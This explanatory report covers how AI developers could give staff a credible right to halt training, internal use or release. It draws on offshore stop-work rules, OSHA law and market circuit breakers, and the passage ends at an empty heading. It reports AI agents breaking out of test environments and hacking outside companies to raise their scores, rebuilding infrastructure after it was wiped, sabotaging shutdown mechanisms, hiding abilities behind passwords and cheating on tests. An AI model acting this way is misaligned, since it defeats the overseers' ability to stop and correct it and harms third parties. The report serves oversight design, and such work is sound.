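# Designing a credible right to halt training or deployment at AI developers

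## What is a right to halt, and where does the idea come from?

A right to halt is a standing power, held by people other than the chief executive, to stop the training, internal use or release of an AI model. The holders do not need permission before using it. The proposal concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its supporters take the idea from oil, construction and some other hazardous industries, where "stop-work authority" allows a worker who believes a job is dangerous to stop it for everyone.

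A halt could apply to any of several stages of AI development. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, often as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Both stages are training runs. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a run, so a halted run can resume from the last copy. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model to write code or do research, before or without any public release. The last stage is release to customers. A company can halt one stage while the others continue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent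 hacks*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted reinforcement learning after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

### Stop-work authority offshore

The US rule for offshore oil and gas, 30 CFR 250.1930, is a short, legally binding example of the industrial version. It dates from April 2013, and the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), has not amended it since. The text, in the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, requires each operator to give all personnel, including contractors, the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when there is an imminent risk or danger.

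The definition of danger covers any condition, activity or practice that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant harm to the environment. A person can therefore stop the work when they are not at risk themselves, and even when nobody on the platform is. The definition sets no time limit, although the word "imminent" suggests a matter of minutes.

Suppose a contractor's deckhand sees a frayed sling on a load that a crane is about to swing across the deck, and she calls a stop. The crane operator must comply immediately, even if he thinks she is wrong. The person in charge of the lift must stop the work in an orderly and safe way, since a load left hanging in the wind is also a hazard. Lifting resumes only when the individual with "ultimate work authority", the final say over operations on the facility, decides that the danger is over or was never there.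 The facility's operator must document that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

Hurwitz wrote in the trade magazine *Offshore* that the immediate supervisor, who has to shut the job down, might have been the more logical person to restart it. He thought the regulator chose someone with broader responsibilities out of caution. He also noted that none of the companies that commented on the draft rule worried about disgruntled employees misusing the power.

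Safety trainers commonly teach the stop-work routine as six steps: stop, notify, investigate, correct, resume, follow up. Of these, the federal rule covers only stopping and resuming. It also imposes a duty to obey the stop and requires operators to train new personnel in the procedure and review it at every safety meeting. Elsewhere, the same regulations require investigation of incidents that had serious consequences, or that management or BSEE judges could have had them. A stop that prevented an accident may therefore pass without any formal inquiry. Employers set the other steps themselves. Under the stop-work directive of NIST, the US standards agency, staff are to stop the activity, warn exposed co-workers to do the same, keep other people away, put up signs, tape or cones to prevent an accidental restart, and notify the line manager.

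The United Steelworkers union supports stop-work authority, but its guide, USW (2022), describes it as a potentially life-saving backstop that should never be the main way to deal with hazards. The union would rather employers removed hazards or engineered them away before workers encountered them. The guide also warns that stop-work authority can be hard to implement successfully.

### Refusing, stopping and reporting

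People often confuse stop-work authority with two weaker powers. A worker with a right to refuse can decline a dangerous task, but the employer can then give it to someone else. A worker who reports a hazard to a manager or regulator leaves the decision to them. Only stop-work authority lets a worker halt the task for everyone. The offshore regulations provide for all three, with reporting in its own section (250.1933). When the regulator first proposed these rules, Crowell & Moring's *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements* listed stopping work and reporting unsafe conditions as separate new elements.

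The general federal law on workplace safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, gives employees much less. The leading case on refusal, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), began in an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught components that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers sometimes stood on the screen to clear it. Several fell partly through, and in June 1974 one fell to his death. The company then forbade anyone to step on the screen or its frame.

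Two maintenance men, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. They complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the plant safety director. They asked the director for a phone number at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number. The next night their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on a section of the old mesh, apparently against the company's own new instructions. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

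The Labor Department sued on their behalf under a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, and the Court unanimously upheld it. The regulation begins by denying that the Act gives workers any general right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions. Then it makes an exception. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, splits the exception into five requirements, and a refusal has to meet every one:

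- The worker has "a reasonable apprehension of death or serious injury". It is not enough to be sincerely frightened; a reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger.
- The worker refuses "in good faith".
- There is "no reasonable alternative", such as a different task or an easy way to do the same one more safely.
- There is "insufficient time" to remove the danger through the ordinary legal channels, which in practice means time to reach OSHA.
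- Where possible, the worker has already asked the employer for "a correction of the dangerous condition" and not got it.

FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* still carried the same conditions in January 2025. They are hard to apply, even for the agency that wrote them. OSHA's public page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, says workers must genuinely believe the danger is imminent, while the desk aid for investigators attached to Garrahan's memorandum says the risk need not be imminent. OSHA closed 165 complaints in the 2014 fiscal year and 138 in the next because it judged that the refusal did not qualify. Garrahan thought staff were deciding some of these complaints wrongly. In one of her examples, an employer told a labourer to use a forklift, which he said he had never been trained to do, and fired him about ten minutes later for refusing. Staff dismissed his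 complaint because he had not contacted OSHA, without finding out whether he had had time to.

Even a refusal that passes the whole test protects only the person who refuses. The U.S. Supreme Court read the regulation as giving workers no power to order the employer to fix the hazard or "to clear the dangerous workplace of others". The regulation does not require the employer to pay workers for work they decline, and they risk being fired if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

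The Court upheld the regulation partly because of these limits. Congress had declined to let Labor Department officials shut down a plant on their own authority, even for a few days. Whirlpool argued that the regulation gave employees the power Congress had withheld from those officials. The Court disagreed because the American right to refuse only lets workers keep themselves out of danger and does not let them halt the plant.

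Reporting a danger does not guarantee a quick halt either. An employee can ask OSHA for an inspection, and an inspector who finds an imminent danger can recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order requiring the employer to remove the danger or keep people out of the area. Many employers will fix the problem before then. But if a factory's owner refuses and has no stop-work policy, a federal judge must order a halt that a deckhand on an oil platform could call herself.

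The right to refuse is close to useless for an engineer at an AI company. The harm she fears from a training run is unlikely to be a physical danger to herself, and if she declines to work on the run, a colleague can continue it.

### How the idea reached AI

An early version of the idea came up on an internet forum, in a discussion of how a developer might build increasingly powerful systems in careful steps. The post that started the discussion, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, argued that an indefinite pause must be a real possibility at each step, and that everyone in a position of power, including engineers, must see being "ready to stop" as one of their main jobs. A commenter brought up stop-work authority and wondered whether top AI labs could adopt something similar in spirit. Someone replied that this was a dream, and several steps away. Nobody worked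 out who would be able to stop what.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, develops the idea much further. She cites as models stop-work authority and the cable that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. She proposes that even junior technical staff be able to halt a training run immediately, with longer pauses requiring approval from more senior staff. She starts with training because harm may occur before release. For instance, a thief could steal a model that only the developer's staff were using, or a sufficiently capable model could escape human control before its training was complete. In her account, pausing a single run is technically easy, but getting the permissions takes time.

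She also notes that any right drawn from *Whirlpool* would let an individual contractor refuse his or her own duties but would not "trigger a project-wide halt". In the same footnote, she writes that stop-work authority is not technically part of federal law. That overlooks the offshore rule, so the legal precedent for stopping a whole operation is stronger than she supposed.

The bigger caveat is that she was designing a hypothetical US government project, and it is not obvious how much of the design carries over to a private company. Her own argument gives some reason for doubt, because she expects competition between companies to undermine their safety commitments. One advantage she sees in a single government project is that it could set thresholds for pausing without that worry.

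By the autumn of 2026, the question had moved to the companies themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) examines who inside an organisation can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, as opposed to recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns. It compares this power to a rocket launch, where the controllers poll each station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to win an argument. The paper also calls for a named person or body to answer for the decision when a company deploys a system despite a serious warning.

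Most of what AI company staff have done so far falls short of a right to halt. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) described workers urging top executives to pause development after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic over his fears about the technology, but executives can listen to such appeals and continue anyway. The 2024 open letter from current and former staff asked for the freedom to warn the public, which is a right to report rather than to halt. Governments have not clearly created a right to halt either. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty AI laws and other instruments, found no halting provision in that year's White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

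### When a halt right is credible

A company could write a right to halt into its policies tomorrow and change nothing. Whether the right is credible depends on four conditions:

- The people who see the hazard can invoke it.
- It takes effect in time.
- Nobody can quietly undo it.
- Using it does not ruin the user.

On paper, the offshore rule addresses each of these. It covers everyone on the facility, requires immediate compliance, allows only one identifiable person, who must leave a written record, to restart the work, and forbids reprisals. The last two provisions are weaker than they look. The rule does not require the operator to show the written decision to the person who stopped the work or to send it to the regulator. If the operator retaliates, BSEE can penalise the company or begin proceedings to disqualify it, but the rule gives a fired worker no way to get her job back.

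An AI developer would have to meet the same conditions with less information. Later sections examine these conditions: what a halt should cover and who may call it, how strong the evidence must be, whether staff would dare to use the power and what would protect them, who may restart the work, and who outside the company backs the halt. All of this assumes that a rule written for cranes and wells can work for AI models.

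## Are AI hazards too unlike industrial ones for the idea to transfer?

The objection is that stop-work authority works offshore because other people can check what the worker saw, whereas AI rarely offers anything to check. A deckhand who stops a lift can point to the frayed sling, but an engineer who wants to stop a training run may have only a test score, a few odd lines in a log or an argument about what the model could do a year from now. The objection combines six differences between the two settings, which weaken different parts of a credible halt.

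### Where the analogy breaks

Staff cannot see or smell a dangerous capability, so they learn that a model has become much better at breaking into computers only if someone runs the right test. A halt right is supposed to belong to the people who see the hazard, but at an AI developer there may be no such people.

The harm may also come months later and far from the company, for instance when a criminal misuses a released model, which makes it hard to say what stopping "in time" would mean. The delay hurts whoever calls the halt, too. A crew can inspect a suspect sling the same afternoon, but an engineer who stops a run may wait years to find out whether she was right, and meanwhile her colleagues will remember the disruption it caused.

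Even when there is evidence of a hazard, a single employee may not have enough of it to recognise the danger. *Who Can Say No?*, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A right to halt would probably not have helped them in May, because they did not know the traffic was a sign of a hazard.

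People disagree about causes as well. When a model misbehaves in a test, one engineer may blame its training and another may blame the test. This makes a halt easier to undo, because a manager who wants to resume can pick whichever explanation makes the problem look harmless. But a disputed cause need not prevent a halt. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded in March 2019, days after the plane's second crash and before anyone had established the cause. Airlines could not fly it again until they had made specified corrections to every aircraft. However, regulators in that case already had two crashes as evidence that something was wrong.

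The worst AI outcomes, such as a system permanently escaping human control, have no record of past cases from which to estimate their probability. A manager can therefore dismiss the worry as speculation and the person who raises it as a nuisance, which makes calling a halt riskier for that person. Perez adds a problem he takes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that a more capable system might attempt only what it expects to get away with. A fall in alarming incidents would then not show that the danger had fallen.

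Finally, an AI agent may already have started tasks on other machines before anyone halts it, whereas a crane stays put when the operator lets go of the controls. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had set up, and the agents built a new one within days once evaluations restarted. Halting such a system could therefore take longer, and the halt might not last.

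Industrial hazards are often less obvious than a frayed sling. In Glasgow in 2004, corroded pipework buried under a factory leaked liquefied petroleum gas into a basement that had no gas detector, and the factory exploded. In 2014, alarms sounded at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, but the operators attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The leaking chemical was methyl mercaptan, and it killed four workers. Industry has had to find ways to stop processes whose hazards workers cannot judge by sight.

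### Four kinds of stop

Perez argues that each technology needs its own way of stopping, and he distinguishes four.

The simplest example is the red button on an escalator. The hazard is in plain view, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe, but people do not always press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then campaigned to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

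Operators have to shut down a refinery or chemical plant in sequence because its vessels hold material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release they want to prevent. Trained staff follow written steps in order, and sensors trigger an automatic shutdown when a reading crosses a limit that engineers set beforehand. Accordingly, California's refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown over a process safety hazard, and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

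Stopping one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it, so the people involved have to coordinate. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern train, it alerts the driver without applying the brakes, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. This system fails when nobody responds to the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

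Perez's fourth kind concerns AI agents. The developer, the customer and the cloud provider can each stop only part of such a system, and the agent can distort the evidence or work around the stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. He accepts that the situations were artificial. In a benchmark built from more realistic ones, shutdown resistance was roughly 16%.

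He also points out that a model only produces output, and an ordinary program has to turn that output into an action such as sending an email. Whatever the model writes, whoever controls the program can revoke its passwords or cut its connection, which should reassure anyone designing a halt.

Much of what a developer's staff might want to halt is more like the refinery than Perez's fourth kind. Pretraining runs on machines that one company controls, and engineers can restart it from a checkpoint, so a sudden stop wastes time and money but releases nothing. Reinforcement learning is harder to stop cleanly if the agents can reach the internet, and a released model is harder still because customers may have built it into their own products.

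### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had registered beforehand. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

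Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it, such as a company that withdrew its product or an agency that suspended a permit. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32 of these stops. The system resisted a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents, one of which involved a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

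Perez then asked whether a stop would have been feasible. He found no incident in which it was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. What was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
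|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

A right to halt provides authority, so it would help where authority is missing. But the pattern reverses for the most autonomous systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. If the same is true of the agents that developers now train, a company could not carry out a halt until it had built the technology to do so. It may not be true of them, because only six of the 30 cases were software agents and most of the rest were vehicles and robots.

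Giving a developer's staff the authority to halt work would not fill most of the gaps that Perez calls legal, either. He decided in advance to count harms from deepfakes and other fabricated media on platforms as legal gaps, because he thought the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. An engineer's power to halt a training run would not remove a deepfake from a website. A reader who thought the main obstacle was the lack of a reliable filter would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead.

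The numbers are rough in other ways too. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology, and the breakdown by type of harm was exploratory, not one of his registered hypotheses. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' answers had matched, he changed five. Some of the boundaries are also hard to follow. Uber suspending its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall docking its security robots within days of one hitting a small child does not.

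The database is a bigger problem here because it collects publicly reported harms from deployed systems. A halt that prevented harm would seldom appear in it, so the 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems. The database also provides very little evidence about what happens when staff want to stop a model that the public has never used.

### Halts for hazards with no physical form

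Stock exchanges halt trading to guard against a hazard that isn't physical, prices falling so fast that sellers run out of buyers. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the US rules, which depend on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. Trading in an individual stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds.

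Exchanges use these halts regularly. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 29 July after its main index fell by more than 8%. Nobody had to prove why prices were falling or what would happen if they fell further. As *Who Can Say No?* points out, exchanges write the rule while everyone is calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Individuals also avoid blame, because no one person chose to stop the market.

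Someone still has to choose the limit, and may choose badly. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with a tighter limit of 5%. It tripped on two of its first four days, as MIT Sloan recounts, and the authorities quickly abolished it. A limit can also change how people behave before they reach it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with such a rule. In the model, prices become more volatile as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data support the model's predictions, although economists disagree about whether this happened in China. Similarly, an AI team close to a limit might rush to finish its training run, or adjust a test so that the model stays just under the limit.

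Amazon's version relies on staff judgement. Marc Onetto, Amazon's former head of operations, described it in McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce*. If customers keep reporting the same fault in a product, a customer-service agent can take the product off the website until Amazon fixes it. Onetto wrote that this eliminated tens of thousands of defects a year and that 98% of the stops concerned a real defect, but he does not show the data behind these figures. Even if the 98% is right, agents may have left any number of faulty products on sale, because the figure covers only the products they stopped.

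Onetto called the practice an "andon cord", after Toyota's stop cable. Baudin (2014), in *When Toyota met e-commerce*, a comment on the article, thought the comparison far-fetched because a production-line worker pulls the cord on noticing anything wrong, without waiting for repeated complaints. His point matters more for AI than it did for Amazon, because waiting for complaints is sensible when each one costs the company a refund, but not when the first failure could be a disaster.

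Onetto himself regarded software as the hard case. He wrote that engineers had not found a way to stop the line and detect defects during development, so customers ended up doing the testing.

### Does AI have an equivalent signal?

Trading halts depend on a falling index, and Amazon's cord depends on repeated complaints. People can recognise these signs of danger without agreeing on a theory to explain them. AI developers have partial equivalents. They can count complaints about a released model, much as Amazon does. Before release, they can test for dangerous capabilities and set a score at which work stops.

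A share index measures the fall that exchanges worry about, whereas a test score is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. The model may also distort the score. Perez cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat.

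An agent's actions are easier to observe than its capabilities. If an agent connects to a computer outside its test environment, a network log can record the connection, and a developer can decide in advance that one such connection stops the run. Software can sometimes give earlier warning. In a study Perez describes, a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

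Some AI hazards are therefore concrete and fast enough for something like stop-work authority. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training. An engineer who catches agents during a break-in is in much the same position as the deckhand, because the danger is immediate, her colleagues can check the log, and she does not need to persuade anyone about the long-term future of AI.

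The objection is much stronger for hazards that build up without any such event. Suppose an engineer fears that a model is gradually becoming good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. No connection log will show this, and she cannot confirm it by examining her own part of the project more closely. The refinery is a better comparison here than the deck of an oil platform. The company needs tests that detect the change, limits it has set in advance, and someone trained to read the results, though La Porte shows that trained people can still misread them.

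## What should a halt cover: training, internal use or public release?

A right to halt should cover every stage of a model's development, but it cannot work the same way at every stage. Engineers can stop pretraining within minutes and resume it later with almost no loss. But once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them, and nobody can take them back. The other stages are harder to stop than pretraining but easier to reverse than publication.

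### Pretraining runs already stop all the time

During pretraining, thousands of chips work in sync. Each processes its share of the data, then the chips combine their results to update the model before the next step begins. In most large runs, one broken chip therefore stops all the others, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run broke down 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a much smaller cluster, treats failures every few hours as a basic feature of large-scale training.

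Bigger runs break down more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole run took their team, mostly Meta employees, up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training. They instead split the run into 10 to 20 groups of chips, each with its own full copy of the model, so that the other groups keep training while one recovers. In a test on about 98,000 chips, this cut the time lost to each failure to 3 minutes.

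Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months across the Chinese company's language-model training jobs, about 17% of the incidents they logged. The engineers mostly wanted to change the code or try a new configuration. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days because of faults and deliberate changes. After a manual restart, engineers sometimes go back several steps and check that the training reproduces its earlier results exactly, which would show that the stop did not harm the model.

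A safety halt could use the same machinery. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's system, so an engineer could let the current step finish, save a checkpoint and stop. Stopping without saving would lose at most about 33 minutes of work, because the system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. These figures support Hastings-Woodhouse's view that getting permission is the slow part of pausing a run.

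The same machinery could also defeat a halt. Recovery software restarts stopped runs, so it might treat a safety halt as another fault and restart the run ten minutes later. Whoever calls the halt needs a way to turn that software off. With Meta's method of splitting the run, the groups can also be in different buildings, so cutting the power to one building would stop some groups and leave the rest training.

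All of these stops were short, however. They are good evidence that stopping does not damage a model, but they do not show that a company could afford to stop for a week.

### What a day's halt costs

If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 to $3 an hour each, a halt that leaves them idle for 24 hours would cost $4.8 million to $7.2 million. An initial halt of one hour would cost $200,000 to $300,000.

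The assumed price is about right for the H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used for Llama 3. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for mid-October. The idle day would cost $6.6 million at the transaction price and $8.5 million at the advertised price. Newer chips cost much more to rent. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius set its on-demand price for Nvidia's B300 at $9.50 an hour from 1 October. At that price, the idle day would cost $22.8 million. A customer renting 100,000 chips would probably negotiate a lower price, and a developer that owns its chips has already paid for them.

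The chips need not stand idle during a long halt either, because the company can use them for smaller experiments or to serve customers. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting chips back from Meta's shared pool could take up to five minutes, which hardly matters after a halt of several days.

Ordinary faults waste chip time, as a halt does. A run that loses 10 minutes in every 18 to restarts wastes $2.7 million to $4 million of chip time a day at the prices in the example. Meta's engineers called that level of waste unacceptable and redesigned the system, so no company would tolerate a halt every day. But even the redesigned system spends only about 80% of its time on useful training, so five ordinary days of training waste about as much chip time as a one-day halt.

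The example leaves out staff time, delayed revenue and any loss of the company's lead over its rivals. Leaving 300 people idle at $3,000 each per day would add $900,000 a day, but most of them could do other work. Delayed revenue could easily be larger. A model expected to bring in $10 million a day would still earn most of that money if it came out a day late, but a newer model may replace it after several months, and then the company would never recover that day's revenue.

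The cost of losing a lead over competitors is the hardest to estimate. A one-day halt will seldom decide which company is ahead, but a month-long halt might, and executives asked to approve a right to halt will worry about the longer one. What a company pays for chips during a halt is a fair guide to the total cost if the halt is short and comes in the middle of a training run, with no release near, but it could be far too low for a long halt.

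### Agents in training and testing

Reinforcement learning with tools is harder to stop because the company has to halt the agents as well as the training software. Pausing the software prevents further changes to the model but does not stop an agent already at work on another machine. Engineers must also freeze the machines the agents are using, cut the agents' network connections and cancel their passwords. This can be quick if the company keeps a list of everything each agent can reach; otherwise, someone has to work that out while the agents are still running.

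Engineers can reload an earlier checkpoint to remove whatever the model has learned since, but they cannot undo actions it has already taken as an agent, such as sending emails or breaking into another company's systems.

Tests of dangerous capabilities need the same precautions, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test. Stopping a test uses up little chip time, but it prevents the company from learning about the hazard, and companies rely on test results to decide what to do next. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks and found rules about when or how often to test in nine of them.

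A halt on a test should also delay any decision that depends on the result. Otherwise, a manager could release the model and correctly say that no test had shown a danger. During the delay, the team can repeat the test on machines without internet access.

### Why a right over releases alone comes too late

A right to halt only public releases could come too late to prevent some harms. Executives might prefer it because it would leave the training schedule alone and a release is a clear event that everyone can recognise, but the developer may have been using the model for months by then. During that time, the model could be stolen or an employee could misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries that a powerful model could manipulate the people supervising it, or speed up AI research until they could no longer keep track. Waiting until release may also be too late to correct some problems.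 METR argues that developers can detect and address certain risks only during training, such as the risk that a model only pretends to share their goals.

A right to halt only public release would not have covered the reinforcement learning that Anthropic and OpenAI paused in 2026. It would also force staff to object at a bad time, after the company has paid for the model and perhaps promised it to customers.

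Companies' own rules don't all cover both development and deployment. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. The count dates from December 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR read.

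Rules for training and public release can miss internal use, because the model is no longer in development and has not reached customers. Some companies have partly closed this gap. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Google DeepMind requires internal approval of a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. If the danger is that the model could automate AI research, the requirement also covers "large scale internal deployments". A small team could still use such a model without that review.

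California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These provisions do not require a developer to halt, and a model could be in use for weeks before the next summary is due.

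The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if its most serious risks are acceptable. They must run lighter tests throughout, but the firm deadline for a full risk assessment is when the model goes on the market. A company could therefore rely on the lighter tests during months of internal use, unless the results prompted a more thorough assessment.

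A right to halt internal use would let staff act during those months. The company can cut off employees' access to a model in minutes by disabling their log-ins. Finding every agent takes longer, because some may be running inside software that tests or merges code without anyone watching. The main drawback is that engineers have to go back to an older model or do the work themselves. Any code the model has already written stays in the company's systems until someone reviews it.

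A halt can cover some uses of a model and allow others. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes approving internal use for some purposes and not others, with a new review before the model gets access to additional systems or data. A company that did this could let an engineer block the model from the training code while her colleagues kept using it to draft documents. She would probably be more willing to call a halt that did not disrupt the whole office. But a narrow halt is safe only if the hazard is confined to the permissions it removes, and she may not know whether it is when she calls the halt.

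### Releases that a company can and cannot take back

In a limited release, the company knows who its customers are, so it can switch off their access and call them to explain. It loses little revenue, although the customers may be annoyed.

A company can usually still reverse a public release if the model runs on servers it controls. But withdrawing the model costs far more, since the company loses income immediately and other businesses may have built products on it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, which METR quotes, the company would withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not reduce the risk by other means. This would not undo what people had already done with the model, such as writing malicious software.

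A halt can stop the release of model weights only before they are uploaded. Afterwards, the company can take down its download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore schedule a waiting period before the upload, during which anyone with the right to halt can stop it. A few days' delay will usually do little harm, and a mistaken halt can be reversed.

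### When stopping is itself risky

Stopping a pretraining run harms nobody outside the company, because nobody is using the model yet. But if a hospital relies on a deployed model to sort patients' messages by urgency and the developer switches it off overnight, an urgent message may sit unread until morning. Where the hazard allows, the developer should warn customers and move them to an older model before shutting down the new one.

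Halting a model can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a company uses one model to monitor agents that run on another, and an engineer halts the monitor because it has started to miss obvious violations. The agents then run unsupervised. She should have stopped the agents before the monitor, much as refinery operators shut down equipment in a set order.

Agents that run in several places are also harder to halt, because if someone stops one, the others may continue the task or start a replacement. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave some missing from both the old database and the new one. For routine halts, the company can let each agent finish its current step. If an agent is in the middle of an attack, engineers should cut it off at once and repair the records later.

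Each stage needs a safe state, a condition the system can stay in for as long as the review takes without causing further harm. Stopping the computation is not always enough, because a thief can steal a checkpoint from a halted run as easily as from an active one. The company also has to protect the file. Anthropic's earlier policy gave the example of keeping a model's weights on an isolated network that serves no other purpose.

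The table lists a proposed safe state for each stage. The time for pretraining is consistent with Meta's figures, and the other times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Stage | Time to reach a safe state | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Minutes | Run stopped, automatic restart off, checkpoint saved and protected |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Minutes, or longer if agents have reached outside systems | Training paused, agents frozen, connections cut, passwords cancelled, logs kept |
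| Dangerous-capability tests | Minutes, or longer if agents have reached outside systems | Test machines isolated, decisions that depend on the result on hold |
| Internal deployment | Minutes for staff access, hours to find every agent | Staff using an older model, agents stopped before their monitors |
| Limited release | Minutes to hours | Customers informed and either cut off or moved to an older model |
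| Public release | Hours | Users moved to an older model, new model withdrawn |
| Release of weights | Immediate before publication, impossible afterwards | Files unpublished and protected |

Several of these safe states depend on an older model, which is useful only if the company keeps it ready to run and has enough chips to serve everyone who will need it. Rehearsing the switch is the way to check both. A company that has never tried it may discover during a halt that its engineers have already retired the older model. Anthropic's earlier policy promised exercises for pausing training and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency.

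## Who should be able to call a halt?

Technical staff working on a model are usually the first to see something wrong with it, so they are the strongest candidates to call an initial halt. The leading developers' published rules do not give them that power. Executives decide, boards can sometimes overrule the executives, and staff can report what they have seen.

### Who can stop a model now

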